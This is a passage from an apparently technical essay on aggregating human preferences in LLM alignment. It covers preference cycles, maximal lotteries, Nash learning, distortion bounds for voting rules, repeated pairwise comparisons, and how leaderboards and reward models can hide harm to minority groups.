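Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but each color loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are also equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that, in practice, a reward model would probably favor one color slightly by accident, and training would then magnify the difference.

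*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings are random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. The proof divides the responses into small separate sets, each with the same chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that none of them does shrinks exponentially as sets are added. With four raters, the proof uses a chance of only 1 in 2,304 for each set of four responses. On that figure alone, it would take about 6,400 responses to make a cycle more likely than not. Real rankings are also not random, because most raters agree that some responses are bad. And a cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if another response beats them all.

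### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Where no option beats all the others, a rule can choose at random instead of breaking the cycle arbitrarily. Let $M(y,z)$ be the majority margin, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ such that, for any other set of probabilities $q$,

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0$$

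In the color example, the maximal lottery picks each color with probability one third. Always choosing red would lose to always choosing green, but the equal mixture ties with every alternative, just as a rock, paper, scissors player who picks each move a third of the time ties on average with any opponent.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, recommend maximal lotteries for comparing AI systems because they have two properties that no deterministic voting rule can combine. Maximal lotteries always select a Condorcet winner if there is one, and if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, merging the groups doesn't change it. Exact copies of an option don't affect the result either, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

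The training counterpart is Nash learning from human feedback. (It takes its name from John Nash's equilibrium for games, and it doesn't maximize Nash welfare.) The developer trains a preference model that reads two responses and predicts the chance that a rater prefers the first. The language model then plays against versions of itself. Each writes a response, the preference model judges the pair, and training makes winning responses more likely. The target is

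$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where π and π′ are two language models and $P$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from the first. With a fixed prompt and no drift penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model this way on cyclic preferences, and it produced each of the three options about a third of the time.

This solves cycles, but it gives a minority no protection against a stable majority. Omit beats both Brief and Full by 80% to 20%, a margin of 0.6. Against a lottery that picks Omit with probability $s$, always writing Omit has an average margin of $0.6(1-s)$, which is positive unless the lottery is Omit alone. Nash learning without a drift penalty would therefore give every student Omit, even if the majority were only 51%. It has the best worst-case guarantee on average utility that anonymous Bradley–Terry comparisons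 allow, according to Halpern and colleagues, but that guarantee weakens as raters choose more consistently.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes alignment in proportion to the population's preferences instead. In its simplest form, the chatbot would write Omit 80% of the time and Full 20%. Low-income students' expected utility would rise from 0.10 to 0.26, but Brief would give them 0.80. Because the choice is random, most of the students who need Full would still get Omit, and average utility would be only 0.484.

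### Does the choice of measure matter in practice?

In an early experiment in 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model to write statements about political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits, that small groups of people in the UK could agree on. The model wrote 16 candidates. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on an opinion that the person had written, and a welfare function combined the predictions to select one. The researchers compared statements selected by average utility, Nash welfare and the worst-off rule, and found no effect of the choice of function on participants' ratings, which ran from 1 to 7.

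Each selection was expected to score best on the measure used to select it, but none did. The only clear difference was that statements selected by average utility scored higher on the worst-off measure than those selected by the worst-off rule. Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the average already raised the lowest ratings, so the three functions led to similar outcomes. Similarly, all three functions select Brief in the running example.

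The reward model may also have contributed. It learned from comparisons, so each person's scores contain the arbitrary constant that can change what the worst-off rule and Nash welfare select. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that people's utilities were comparable. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with accurate utilities, or with candidates as different as Omit and Full.

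Ordinal rules can agree in practice too. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares five versions of a small Llama model, most of them trained on feedback from differently composed groups of raters. Five ranking methods, including Borda, Copeland and Bradley–Terry, put the models in the same order. This suggests that the choice among ordinal rules may matter little when some models are better overall, but none of these methods measures how much anyone gains.

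The choice of aggregation rule matters more when preferences conflict. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three language models on 600 sets of group preferences for which two aggregation rules select different winners. When nobody specified a rule, all three models picked a winner every time, but they differed in how often their picks matched each rule. They still differed when users left the choice of rule to them. When told which rule to apply, they picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials. A group that asks a chatbot to pick a restaurant may therefore get an answer that depends on the model, without learning that another rule would have selected a different restaurant.

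In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test on feedback about chatbots. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters over language model responses, each described by 15 features, and calculated how each rater would fare under three rules. One rule maximized average utility, one reproduced ordinary RLHF, and one followed the preferences of a randomly chosen rater. They measured welfare as a gain or loss relative to picking one of two responses at random. Some raters did worse under all three rules than with random picks.

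A fourth rule maximized average utility while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this amounts to maximizing a weighted average, with extra weight for the people whom the floor protects. In the running example, if the floor is each student's expected utility from one of the three responses picked at random (about 0.53 for high-income students and 0.60 for low-income ones), only Brief meets it for both groups. In the raters' data, floors removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and tighter floors lowered it more. Most of the decrease came from accommodating the preferences of a small number of raters, which greatly lowered everyone else's welfare.

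These results are calculated from fitted preferences, not from language models retrained under each rule. Like other averages of fitted rewards, the averages also give more weight to consistent raters. A floor at the random-pick level is less fragile, because whether a rater gains or loses relative to their own reference point doesn't depend on the scale of their fitted utilities.

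## Can average utility be recovered from comparisons?

A vote does not record how much a rater gains, so a developer who wants to maximize average utility has to infer those gains. In some populations, the response that wins the vote also has the highest average utility. In others, the votes are consistent with any of several responses being the best, and the developer can only limit how far the chosen response's average utility falls short of the highest.

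### When votes and average utility agree

Each rater's utility for a response can be written as the population's average plus a personal deviation:

$$u_i(y) = \bar u(y) + \varepsilon_i(y)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by average utility if the deviations are independent across responses and identically distributed. Small differences between deviations must also be possible, so that a slightly better response wins slightly more often. The chance that a random rater prefers $y$ to $z$ then depends only on $\bar u(y) - \bar u(z)$, through the same function for every pair. A response with higher average utility therefore wins at least as often against every opponent and has a higher Borda score. Raters can still disagree a great deal under these conditions.

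The running example breaks this condition. High-income students' utility for Omit is 0.09 above the average, and low-income students' is 0.36 below it. For Full, high-income students' utility is 0.08 below the average, and low-income students' is 0.32 above it. The deviations are not independent either, because every student who likes Omit less than average likes Full more than average. Independence also fails whenever some raters share a taste for a kind of response, such as long ones, because raters who like one long response more than average are then more likely to like another.

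With two responses, a weaker condition is enough. If raters make no mistakes, a majority votes to switch when the median gain from switching is positive, and switching raises average utility when the mean gain is positive. The two criteria therefore agree whenever the median and mean gains have the same sign. Economists call such a population concordant. The students are not concordant, because their median gain is −0.05 and their mean gain is 0.12 when they switch from Omit to Full.

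The economist Marcus Pivato has argued that concordance is common. *Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato 2015) proves that a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest average utility if the distribution of utilities meets a certain condition. This condition is very likely to hold in a large population if people's utilities are generated by certain plausible random processes. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) shows that the Borda rule and several others can often find the best option, or one close to it, in large populations with certain statistical regularities, even when data about utilities are very noisy.

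Size alone does not produce these regularities, since a million students with the same mix of incomes as a hundred would have the same median and mean gains. The median and mean stop agreeing when gains are lopsided, as they are when a few people need a feature that most find slightly annoying. Chatbots have many such features, including safety warnings and explanations for beginners.

Voluntary voting might correct some of the imbalance. The legal scholar John Hart Ely suggested in 1977 that people with little at stake are less likely to vote, so elections reflect how strong preferences are. For Full to beat Omit, low-income students would have to be more than four times as likely to vote as high-income students. Voting on Arena is also voluntary, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no reason to vote more often.

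### What a vote reveals without further assumptions

In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) asks what a planner can learn from a vote without assuming anything about how preferences vary. He does assume that everyone votes without mistakes and that utilities run from 0 to 1 on a scale that is comparable between people. The planner knows how well the status quo serves people, but the vote is the planner's only information about the proposal.

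Take Omit as the status quo and Full as the proposal. The 20% who vote for Full must get more from it than the 0.10 they get from Omit, and at most 1. The 80% who vote against it must get less than 0.55, and at least 0. Full's average utility therefore lies between

$$0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.64$$

The true value of 0.58 is in this range, but so is Omit's average of 0.46. Manski shows that the range includes the status quo's average utility however the vote turns out, so the vote cannot establish which option is better. (A unanimous vote is the exception.)

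The planner still has to choose, and one approach, minimax regret, is to pick the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the better choice, is smallest. Keeping Omit could lose at most 0.64 − 0.46 = 0.18, and switching to Full could lose at most 0.46 − 0.02 = 0.44, so the planner keeps Omit. Manski proves that under this rule the planner always adopts the proposal if its vote share exceeds the status quo's average utility. Here the vote share is 0.20, below Omit's average utility of 0.46.

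A majority vote uses a threshold of one half however good the status quo is. Under minimax regret, 20% support would be enough to replace a status quo whose average utility is 0.15, but replacing one whose average is 0.80 would take more than 80%. When the status quo is very good, the proposal's supporters have little to gain and its opponents may have a lot to lose. A developer who compares a new model with its predecessor would therefore want to know how well the predecessor serves people, which the win rate between them does not measure. In the running example, however, even this rule keeps the response with the lower average utility. The rule limits the possible loss, but it still lacks information about how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

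### Equal win rates, unequal utilities

Mistakes supply some of that information, because raters who barely care choose almost at random, as the calculations with different values of β showed. If the chance of preferring $y$ to $z$ rose in a straight line with the utility gap, the win rate would even reveal the difference in average utility exactly:

$$P(y \succ z) = \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,\big(\bar u(y) - \bar u(z)\big)$$

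Here $c$ is the slope of the line. But the logistic curve is nearly straight only around its middle and flattens away from it. With β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance from 50% to 62%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 99.3%. The second gap is ten times as large but moves the chance only four times as far, so large gains count for less than they would in proportion to their size.

Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to construct a population in which votes reveal nothing about average utility. One response, which I will call Special here for lack of a better name, competes with many ordinary ones:

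| Raters | Share | Utility of Special | Utility of each ordinary response | Chance of picking Special |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Large group | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |

The figures are for β = 5. The small group picks Special almost every time, and the large group picks the ordinary response slightly more often than Special. Together they give Special a win rate of exactly 50% against every ordinary response, although Special's average utility is 0.199 and each ordinary response's is 0.080. Ordinary responses also tie with each other, since every rater is indifferent between them.

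If each rater makes one comparison, the data look like a series of coin flips whichever response is the special one. Adding raters or knowing β does not help. A developer can only guess, and with many ordinary responses the guess will almost always be wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can rank responses by average utility in every population, even with unlimited error-free comparisons of every pair.

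### Distortion

A method that cannot always find the best response may still find a reasonably good one. Distortion measures how badly it can do:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility of any response}}{\text{average utility the method delivers}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best response, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half the possible average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1. The number of raters is unlimited, so the measure leaves out sampling error.

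Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, assuming that voters make no mistakes. Under that assumption, the Borda rule's distortion is unbounded. Suppose 51% of raters get 0.001 from A and nothing from B, while 49% get 1 from B and nothing from A. A wins the vote, although B's average utility is more than 900 times as high. If the same raters chose with β = 5, the 51% would vote almost at random and B would win 74% of comparisons.

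Gölz and colleagues therefore assume that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. From the population with the special response, they derive a limit that applies to every method that sees one comparison per rater. If the large group's stake shrinks from 0.1 towards zero, and the small group shrinks with it to preserve the ties, the ratio of average utilities rises from 2.48 to 2.53. For any β, the limit is

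$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

No method can guarantee a lower distortion than this when there are many responses.

Several comparisons per rater could help, because a method could look for patterns in each rater's answers, but common voting rules don't benefit. If the ordinary responses become very slightly better, Special loses every head-to-head majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet loser. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any rule that picks a Condorcet loser no more often than a random draw would. Most people would consider this condition a virtue in a voting rule, and both the Borda rule and maximal lotteries meet it.

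### How the guarantees follow

The proof that some methods do have finite distortion replaces the logistic curve σ with straight lines. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4. A line from the middle of the curve to its value at the largest possible gap has the smaller slope

$$\ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

When a rater prefers $y$, the curve lies below the steep line, and when the rater prefers $z$, it lies below the shallow one. Since utilities cannot be negative, both cases satisfy

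$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(y)-u(z))\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}u(y) - \ell\,u(z)\right)$$

The right side is linear, so averaging it over raters turns individual utilities into average utilities. With β = 5, this gives

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.25\,\bar u(y) - 0.493\,\bar u(z)$$

If $y$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $z$, the right side cannot be negative. The average utility of $z$ is then at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times that of $y$.

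The guarantee for maximal lotteries follows almost immediately. A maximal lottery at least ties on average with every response, including the one with the highest average utility, so its distortion is at most 2.53. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower distortion.

The Borda winner has a weaker guarantee because it may lose to the best response. Its win rate against the pool is at least 50%, so the pool's average utility is at most 2.53 times the winner's. The Borda winner also scores at least as high as the best response does against that pool. Applying the straight-line bounds to this second comparison introduces another factor of 2.53, and the two together give an upper bound of 6.42. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations that put a floor under Borda's distortion, and their formulas give these values:

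| β | Limit for any method, attained by maximal lotteries | Borda's distortion is at least | Borda's distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 17.7 | 100 |

All the guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent, because consistent raters' choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response to another. To judge which row is realistic, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a rater picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. That implies β = 4.6 and a limit of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. An error rate of 0.01% would imply β = 9.2 and a limit of 4.6.

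In the running example, the two rules select different options at β = 20. Brief wins 52% of votes against Omit and 54% against Full, so a maximal lottery selects Brief, which has the highest average utility. With a uniform pool, the Borda rule selects Omit by a tenth of a percentage point, because Omit does better against Full than Brief does. Once β exceeds about 26, Omit wins both of its contests, and a maximal lottery selects it too.

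### Training close to a reference model

These bounds apply when training can move all probability to the chosen response. In practice, the drift penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, and ordinary RLHF can then do far worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with the earlier case, in which the model hardly ever writes the popular response C and training favors B over A. A is worth 1/β to the large majority, and B is worth 1 to a minority whose share is 10/(10 + $e^\beta$). A's average utility is therefore about 3 times B's at β = 5, 220 times at β = 10 and 2.4 million times at β = 20.

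Most comparisons in the data involve C, so the fit is less accurate on the rare comparisons between A and B, where most raters prefer A. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method that skips the separate reward model, has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so it fails in the same way.

Nash learning avoids the problem by using the comparisons between A and B directly. Its solution at least ties with every model that is equally close to the reference model, including the one with the highest average utility, so the straight-line argument still works and the guarantee stays at 2.53 for β = 5. The guarantee only compares models within the same distance of the reference, so it is of little use if all of them are poor.

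The exponential losses depend on an extreme mismatch between the comparison pool and the language model. At β = 10, raters in the proof see C tens of thousands of times as often as A, yet the model almost never writes C. The mismatch disappears when raters compare responses sampled from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. The result is therefore most relevant to developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

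### What worst-case bounds leave out

Distortion measures how a method performs on the population that is worst for it, which may be very different from the people who use a chatbot. In the running example, even a method that always chose Omit would achieve an average utility of 0.46 out of a possible 0.584, a ratio of 1.27. The bounds don't measure how often populations like the one with the special response occur, but they do show that a tie is weak evidence of equal value. This matters at the top of leaderboards, where win rates are often close to 50%.

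Like the percentage gains in Caoui's study, the ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. A large distortion can therefore reflect a small loss when all the responses have utility near zero.

The assumption that everyone has the same β matters more. If the people with the most at stake chose at random, perhaps because they could not judge the responses, their votes would not reflect their interests. A slight preference among everyone else would then decide the result, and distortion would be unbounded.

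### Asking the same rater again

Asking raters the same question twice can reveal disagreement that we can't detect from single votes. Suppose each rater in the population with the special response compares Special with the same ordinary response twice, and mistakes in the two answers are independent. About 31% of raters pick Special both times, and about 31% pick the ordinary response both times. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 25%, so we can tell that raters disagree.

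Two answers from each rater still don't show which response is better. In a mirror-image population, the small group gets 1 from every ordinary response and the large group gets 0.1 from Special. Each pair of answers is exactly as common there as in the original population, but Special now has the lower average utility. A third answer from each rater distinguishes the two populations. In the original, 23.8% of raters pick Special three times and 19.3% pick the ordinary response three times. In the mirror image, these figures are reversed.

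*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) solves the general problem of ranking models by average utility when each rater compares two models on one task $d$ times. If $p$ is a rater's chance of preferring the first model, $d$ answers per rater reveal only the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$. Two populations can have the same averages and still rank the models in opposite orders. But the difference in average utility between such populations shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. The number of repetitions therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, and no method can improve on this rate.

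The obvious method does much worse. It estimates each rater's utility gap from their answers, limits the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over raters. When a rater's true gap is 1, errors can only make the estimate too low, and adding more raters does not remove this bias. Aiyer and Shao show that the method can need a number of repetitions proportional to 1/Δ². Their better methods use the identity

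$$u(A) - u(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

The chance that A wins $k$ times in a row is $p^k$, so a developer can use runs of identical answers to estimate each term without bias. With $d$ answers, the developer can estimate the first $d$ terms, and the error from leaving out the rest shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

The number of repetitions can be large even though it grows logarithmically. To keep the bias below an eighth of the gap when the gap is 0.1, the error bound in the proof requires 12 repetitions at β = 1 but 377 at β = 5. For a gap of 0.01, these numbers rise only to 18 and 641. They are sufficient for one kind of method, so fewer repetitions may be enough.

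A randomized version reduces the average number of repetitions per rater. It draws a random number of repetitions for each rater, usually a small one, and gives the later terms extra weight to make up for the raters who stopped early. The average then stays constant as the gap Δ shrinks. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 to 0.002, it was between 1 and 2.24. The number of raters still has to grow roughly with 1/Δ², so telling similar models apart still requires many raters.

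All of this assumes that β is known and the same for everyone, and that a rater's repeated answers are independent. But people remember what they just said, and repeating an answer from memory adds no information. Showing raters new responses from the same two models each time would reduce this problem, but raters could then change their answers because the responses differ rather than because their preferences are weak.

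### Other sources of information

Assumptions about how preferences vary can replace some repetitions. Halpern and colleagues describe results for raters whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, such as length or tone. A rater's answer about one pair is then also evidence about other pairs with similar features. Under further conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences, as noted earlier. The result is reliable only if the features include whatever matters to the people with the most at stake.

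Another option is to show raters three responses and ask for the best. Each choice contains two comparisons by the same rater, since the chosen response beats both others. According to Halpern and colleagues, such choices provide essentially complete information about the distribution of preferences in one class of models, again under structural assumptions.

Response times may also help, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better for them. A site can record them without asking raters extra questions. For chatbot responses, though, the time also depends on how long the texts are and how fast the rater reads, so a developer would have to separate these effects from strength of preference.

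Ordinary voting in Arena's early data was far from these designs. Aiyer and Shao report that its January 2024 dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or about 2.7 votes each. The randomized method used fewer votes per rater in the simulations, so the total number of votes is not the main obstacle. The method needs repeated votes on the same task and the same two models, including long runs from a few raters, while Arena's visitors normally get a new pair of models for each conversation.

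## Which aggregates hide harm to a minority

Even an exact measure of average utility would not show whether a change had hurt anyone, because some people's gains can offset other people's losses. Harm here means a loss relative to a stated alternative, since the same response can be a gain compared with one alternative and a loss compared with another. For example, Brief gives low-income students 0.70 more than Omit does, but 0.10 less than Full.

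### How many people lose, and how much

If the same raters compare an old response with a new one, make no mistakes and are never indifferent, the new response's win rate is the share of raters who gain from the change. The rest lose, but the win rate doesn't measure how much. The change in average utility reflects the net size of the gains and losses, without showing how many raters gain or lose.

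| Change | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Win rate of the new response | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full to Omit | +0.05 | −0.80 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Full to Brief | +0.03 | −0.10 | 80% | +0.004 |
| Change A (invented) | +0.10 | −0.30 | 80% | +0.02 |
| Change B (invented) | +0.05 | −0.10 | 80% | +0.02 |

A developer who requires both a majority of wins and a higher average would reject the change from Full to Omit and accept the other three. Changes A and B have the same win rate and the same effect on average utility, but low-income students lose three times as much under A. Reporting the average loss among the people who lose would reveal the difference.

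These figures also cover only one change at a time, but developers update their chatbots often. If the same students lose under change A three times, they lose 0.90 in total while everyone else gains 0.30. If a different fifth of students loses in each of five updates, everyone ends up 0.10 better off, with four gains of 0.10 and one loss of 0.30. Each update looks the same in both cases, so evaluators can only tell them apart by following the same people, or at least the same groups, from one update to the next.

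When raters make mistakes, the win rate doesn't even correctly measure how many people are worse off. This is why Omit loses to Full at β = 5, although 80% of students are better off with Omit.

### Two populations with identical win rates

Even a complete table of pairwise win rates between the models on a leaderboard can hide a large group of dissatisfied users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two populations that rank six models, called A to F here. In the first, 60% of users rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, there are ten different rankings, each held by 10% of users.

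The researchers chose the ten rankings so that every pair of models splits 60% to 40% in both populations, always in favor of the earlier letter. Any method that uses only pairwise win rates therefore gives both populations the same leaderboard. Bradley–Terry ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F's average win rate | 40% | 40% |
| Users who rank F first | 40% | 0% |
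| Users who rank F fourth | 0% | 100% |
| Users whose favorite is among A, B and C | 60% | 100% |
| Users who prefer F to all of A, B and C | 40% | 0% |

Suppose people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Everyone in population 2 finds their favorite, but for 40% of users in population 1, the top three are the models they like least. F has a 40% win rate in both populations, even though nobody much minds it in one and people either love or reject it in the other.

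Two votes from each user are enough to tell these populations apart. In population 1, everyone who prefers F to A also prefers F to B. In population 2, nobody who prefers F to A prefers F to B. A leaderboard that pools votes without linking them to users discards this information.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues propose to rank models so that no large group is shut out of the top places. They use a condition called local stability, which comes from research on electing committees. Let $W_k$ be the top $k$ models. The list is locally stable if, for every model $y$ outside it,

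$$\text{share of users who prefer } y \text{ to every model in } W_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}$$

If a group is large enough to deserve one of the $k$ places, there should be no excluded model that everyone in the group prefers. A ranking is locally stable if its top $k$ models meet this condition for every $k$.

In population 1, the top two models pass because the 40% who prefer F are fewer than half, but the top three fail because 40% is more than a third. Moving F up to third place makes the ranking pass at every length. The same change would be slightly worse for population 2, where the 20% of users who like C best would no longer find it in the top three.

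The condition protects only groups that are large relative to the list. It doesn't guarantee a group of 20% a place in the top five, however much its members lose, because it uses only rankings. It is also useful only for choosing several models. With $k = 1$ the limit is 100%, so any single response passes, including Omit. Local stability can therefore improve a leaderboard, but it can't guide a developer who trains one chatbot to give everyone the same answer.

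To find stable rankings, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a method that selects models in rounds, each time searching for models that serve the users still dissatisfied after earlier rounds. The method needs several comparisons from each user, and the number grows roughly in proportion to $k$. The site must also choose the pairs based on earlier answers. Existing collections of votes don't meet these requirements. The proof is also weak for short lists. For a single list, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to slightly more than 16/$k$, which is no limit for lists of 16 models or fewer. The method did much better than this in the simulations.

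### A simulation based on Arena votes

Haghtalab and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking violates local stability under more realistic conditions. They took LMArena's dataset of about 140,000 votes, kept the 20 highest-ranked models and fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompts. They then simulated users, assigned each to one category, with more users in larger categories, and gave each user that category's ranking with some random changes. They multiplied a ranking's probability by a constant φ for each pair of models it ordered differently from the category's ranking, so a low φ means that users within a category nearly agree.

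The researchers ran each simulation five times. With φ = 0.1, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed at the top four and the top five. With φ = 0.5, it failed only at the top five. With φ = 0.9, it never failed, because preferences varied so much that no large group agreed on an excluded model. Both of the researchers' own ranking methods passed at every list length and every value of φ.

A failure at the top five means that more than 20% of simulated users preferred one excluded model to all five. But the groups are categories of prompts rather than people, so someone who writes both code and stories would belong to two of them. The simulation therefore shows that differences between tasks are large enough to make a single ranking unstable if different people do different tasks. It doesn't show how much those people would lose, since the 20 best models may all be good enough for them.

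### Differences between groups of raters

Data on who the raters are give more direct evidence. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) presents HUMAINE, a leaderboard that collects raters' age, ethnicity and political affiliation. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did better among older raters and came first in the oldest groups. Models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places, so these shifts in rank show that groups differ but don't measure how much a group loses by using the overall winner.

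Such differences are also hard to measure in small groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that HUMAINE has 174,000 votes on 33 models. For a subset of 15 models, the votes per ethnic group range from 1,392 to 14,266. If each group's votes were spread evenly over the 105 possible pairs, the smallest group would have about 13 votes per pair, and a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 27 percentage points. The margin for the largest group would be about eight points.

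In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) examined how well a small Llama model had learned the preferences of different groups through training. They drew 425 test comparisons from each of two datasets built to capture diverse values: PRISM, which has more than 1,500 raters, and the English part of Community Alignment. For each comparison, they measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the trained model made the rater's preferred response than the rejected one.

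They then averaged these margins twice, first weighting each comparison equally and then weighting each level of education equally. In both datasets, the education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to fall below both averages. Their poor results barely lower the first average because they contribute so few comparisons to it. However, with 425 comparisons in all, the smallest groups' averages rest on few votes. A low margin also doesn't necessarily mean that the model serves a group badly, because the margin would also be lower if the group's members disagree with one another or make more mistakes, as they may.

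Reward models also match some groups' views better than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers 60 demographic groups gave to 493 US survey questions. Each model scored every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and measured their similarity to each group's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

The groups ranked in a fairly similar order across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. If the models had unrelated preferences, it would be close to zero. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and they also fitted people with incomes below $30,000 well. So a group that is badly served in the running example can score better than others on another measure.

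The level of fit depended mostly on the reward model, with similarity to the answers of all respondents together ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 on PRISM. Part of this may come from the method, because a reward model whose scores lie close together predicts nearly even splits on every question, so it resembles groups whose members are divided. Matching a group's survey answers also doesn't in itself benefit the group. The study is stronger evidence that pooled training consistently favors some groups' opinions than that it makes the other groups worse off.

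### Opposite biases that cancel

A total can also look neutral because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models 2,123 pairs of sentences, each with one that fits a social stereotype and one that contradicts it. A model without bias would prefer each kind about half the time. The results for Skywork-8B, a popular open reward model, are converted here from log-odds to percentages:

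| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Share in which the model preferred the sentence against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The 49% total makes Skywork-8B look almost neutral, but the model favored stereotypes about gender and professions and opposed those about race. The religion result is uncertain because it is based on only 78 pairs. The gender result isn't peculiar to Skywork-8B, since 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite.

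This experiment concerns stereotypes, but the same arithmetic applies when raters disagree and an update helps one group and hurts another. Equal weights don't solve the problem, since the plain average of the four percentages is also 49%. A developer has to report the categories separately.

### Equal weight for each group

Giving every group equal weight helps when a large group's gains hide a small group's losses. In the running example, it raises the low-income students' weight from 20% to 50%. The averages are then 0.70 for Full, 0.665 for Brief and 0.325 for Omit.

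Weighting the groups equally makes each low-income student count four times as much as each high-income student. Weighting groups by their share of users, by contrast, only corrects for who happened to vote. The result of equal weighting also depends on where the group boundaries are. Splitting high-income students into two groups reduces the low-income students' weight from half to a third. This raises Omit's weighted win rate over Full from 50% to 67%, although no student's preferences have changed.

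Equal weights also make the result noisier, because they give extra influence to small groups, whose results are the least precise. Each group's average can still hide harm to a minority within the group. For example, high-income students whose parents refuse to pay for college might need Full as much as low-income students do, but the high-income average would hide their losses.

### Scoring by the worst-served group

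The worst-off rule from social choice theory has counterparts in language model training. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits one reward model per group and updates the language model at each step using the group with the lowest reward. Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) uses no reward models and shifts weight towards the groups whose preferences the language model has learned least well. Both methods require knowing which group each rater belongs to.

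*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares three ways of combining groups' rewards: the plain average, the lowest reward, and a weighted combination that adapts during training. The adaptive method keeps a running score from 0 to 1 for each group and gives more weight to groups with low scores. A group that scores 0.1 lower than another gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight, but every group keeps some influence. The researchers trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to predict how groups answer survey questions.

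The adaptive method improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. On questions from an international survey, it also gave that group a higher score than training on the lowest reward did, for all three models. Bakker and colleagues' early experiment with group statements suggested the same. Srewa and colleagues explain that training on the lowest reward ignores information the model could learn from the other groups' rewards.

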